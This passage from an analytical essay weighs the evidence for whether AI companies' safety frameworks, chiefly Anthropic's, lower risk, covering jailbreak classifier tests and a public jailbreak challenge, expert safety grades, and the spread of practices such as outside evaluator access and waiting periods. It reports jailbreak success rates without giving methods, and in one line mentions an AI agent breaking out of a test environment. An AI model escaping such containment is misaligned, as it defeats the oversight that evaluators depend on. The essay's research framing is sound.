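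Tests of safeguards come closest to the comparison between the two identical developers, because a company can test the same model with and without a protection. Sharma and colleagues tested a Claude model with 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get past its refusals. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. This effect is large and well measured, and if Anthropic deployed the classifiers in May 2025 because of its policy, the policy deserves some of the credit.

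But fewer successful attempts do not translate directly into fewer attacks. In Anthropic's public challenge to test the classifiers in February 2025, four of 339 participants passed all eight levels. A terrorist needs to succeed only once, but may then lack the skill or materials to use the advice. The safeguard's effect on risk depends on how many people try and how persistent they are, which the test doesn't measure.

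The effect of the six-week delay is even harder to estimate. Anthropic could compare, before and after the work, how long hired hackers take to reach its protected weights or how often a model breaks its instructions in the same tests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers the measures a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, probably under an international agreement. If Lifland is right, even a clear improvement in Anthropic's tests would leave most of the danger in place. Amodei thinks that good choices by developers and governments can make the risks very small, and neither he nor Lifland has a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

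### What expert grades can't establish

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index takes a broader approach. Seven expert reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators, and the grades ranged from C+ to F. Experts can weigh evidence that no single test captures, such as whether a company's account of an incident is frank. The reviewers gave no company more than a C+, so they seem to have thought every company had serious work left to do.

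The index cannot show what safety frameworks achieve. Earlier editions graded frameworks as a separate area, so a company could raise its overall grade by publishing a better framework, and any link between good frameworks and good grades would partly result from the scoring. Careful companies may also be more likely both to write detailed frameworks and to do well in other areas, even if the frameworks have no effect.

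Agreement among the seven reviewers would not make their grades more accurate, since they draw largely on the same disclosures. A C+ doesn't correspond to any particular chance of an accident, and nobody knows whether a company with a C is half as dangerous as one with a D. The reviewers could make their judgements testable by also forecasting events, such as which companies will report an agent breaking out of a test environment in the next year. After several editions, people could check whether the better-graded companies had fewer incidents for a given amount of use. The same check would be useful for SaferAI's scores of the frameworks' wording.

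### How far the practice has spread

The most visible effect of safety frameworks is their spread to twelve companies, but the Seoul deadline probably explains many of the later frameworks better than Anthropic's example does. Even OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the first to follow Anthropic, might have published something without its example, because the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

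Copying a safeguard matters more than copying a type of document. According to AINews, Anthropic says some developers have adopted classifiers against biological misuse similar to its own. If they did so because Anthropic had shown that the classifiers worked at an acceptable cost, its policy may have lowered risk at companies it didn't control. This may be the largest benefit any framework has had, though the claim about adoption comes from the company that would get the credit. The other developers faced the same danger at the same time and could have arrived at the same solution independently.

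Companies can copy weaker rules as well as stronger ones. At least six frameworks now let a company change its safeguards in response to competitors' conduct. Amodei says recruits tell other companies which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, but Mowshowitz argues that candidates who want to work at Anthropic may praise those practices to fit in, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much the practices matter to recruits. He also argues that a company racing to build more powerful AI encourages its competitors to race, and that they may copy its speed along with its safety practices.

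The spread of two newer practices should be easier to trace. Anthropic has given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access". After Anthropic committed to this, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for similar steps across the industry, so a competitor that now follows could be responding to either. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. If other developers adopt a waiting period before any government asks them to, Anthropic's example will be a much more plausible cause than it was in 2023.
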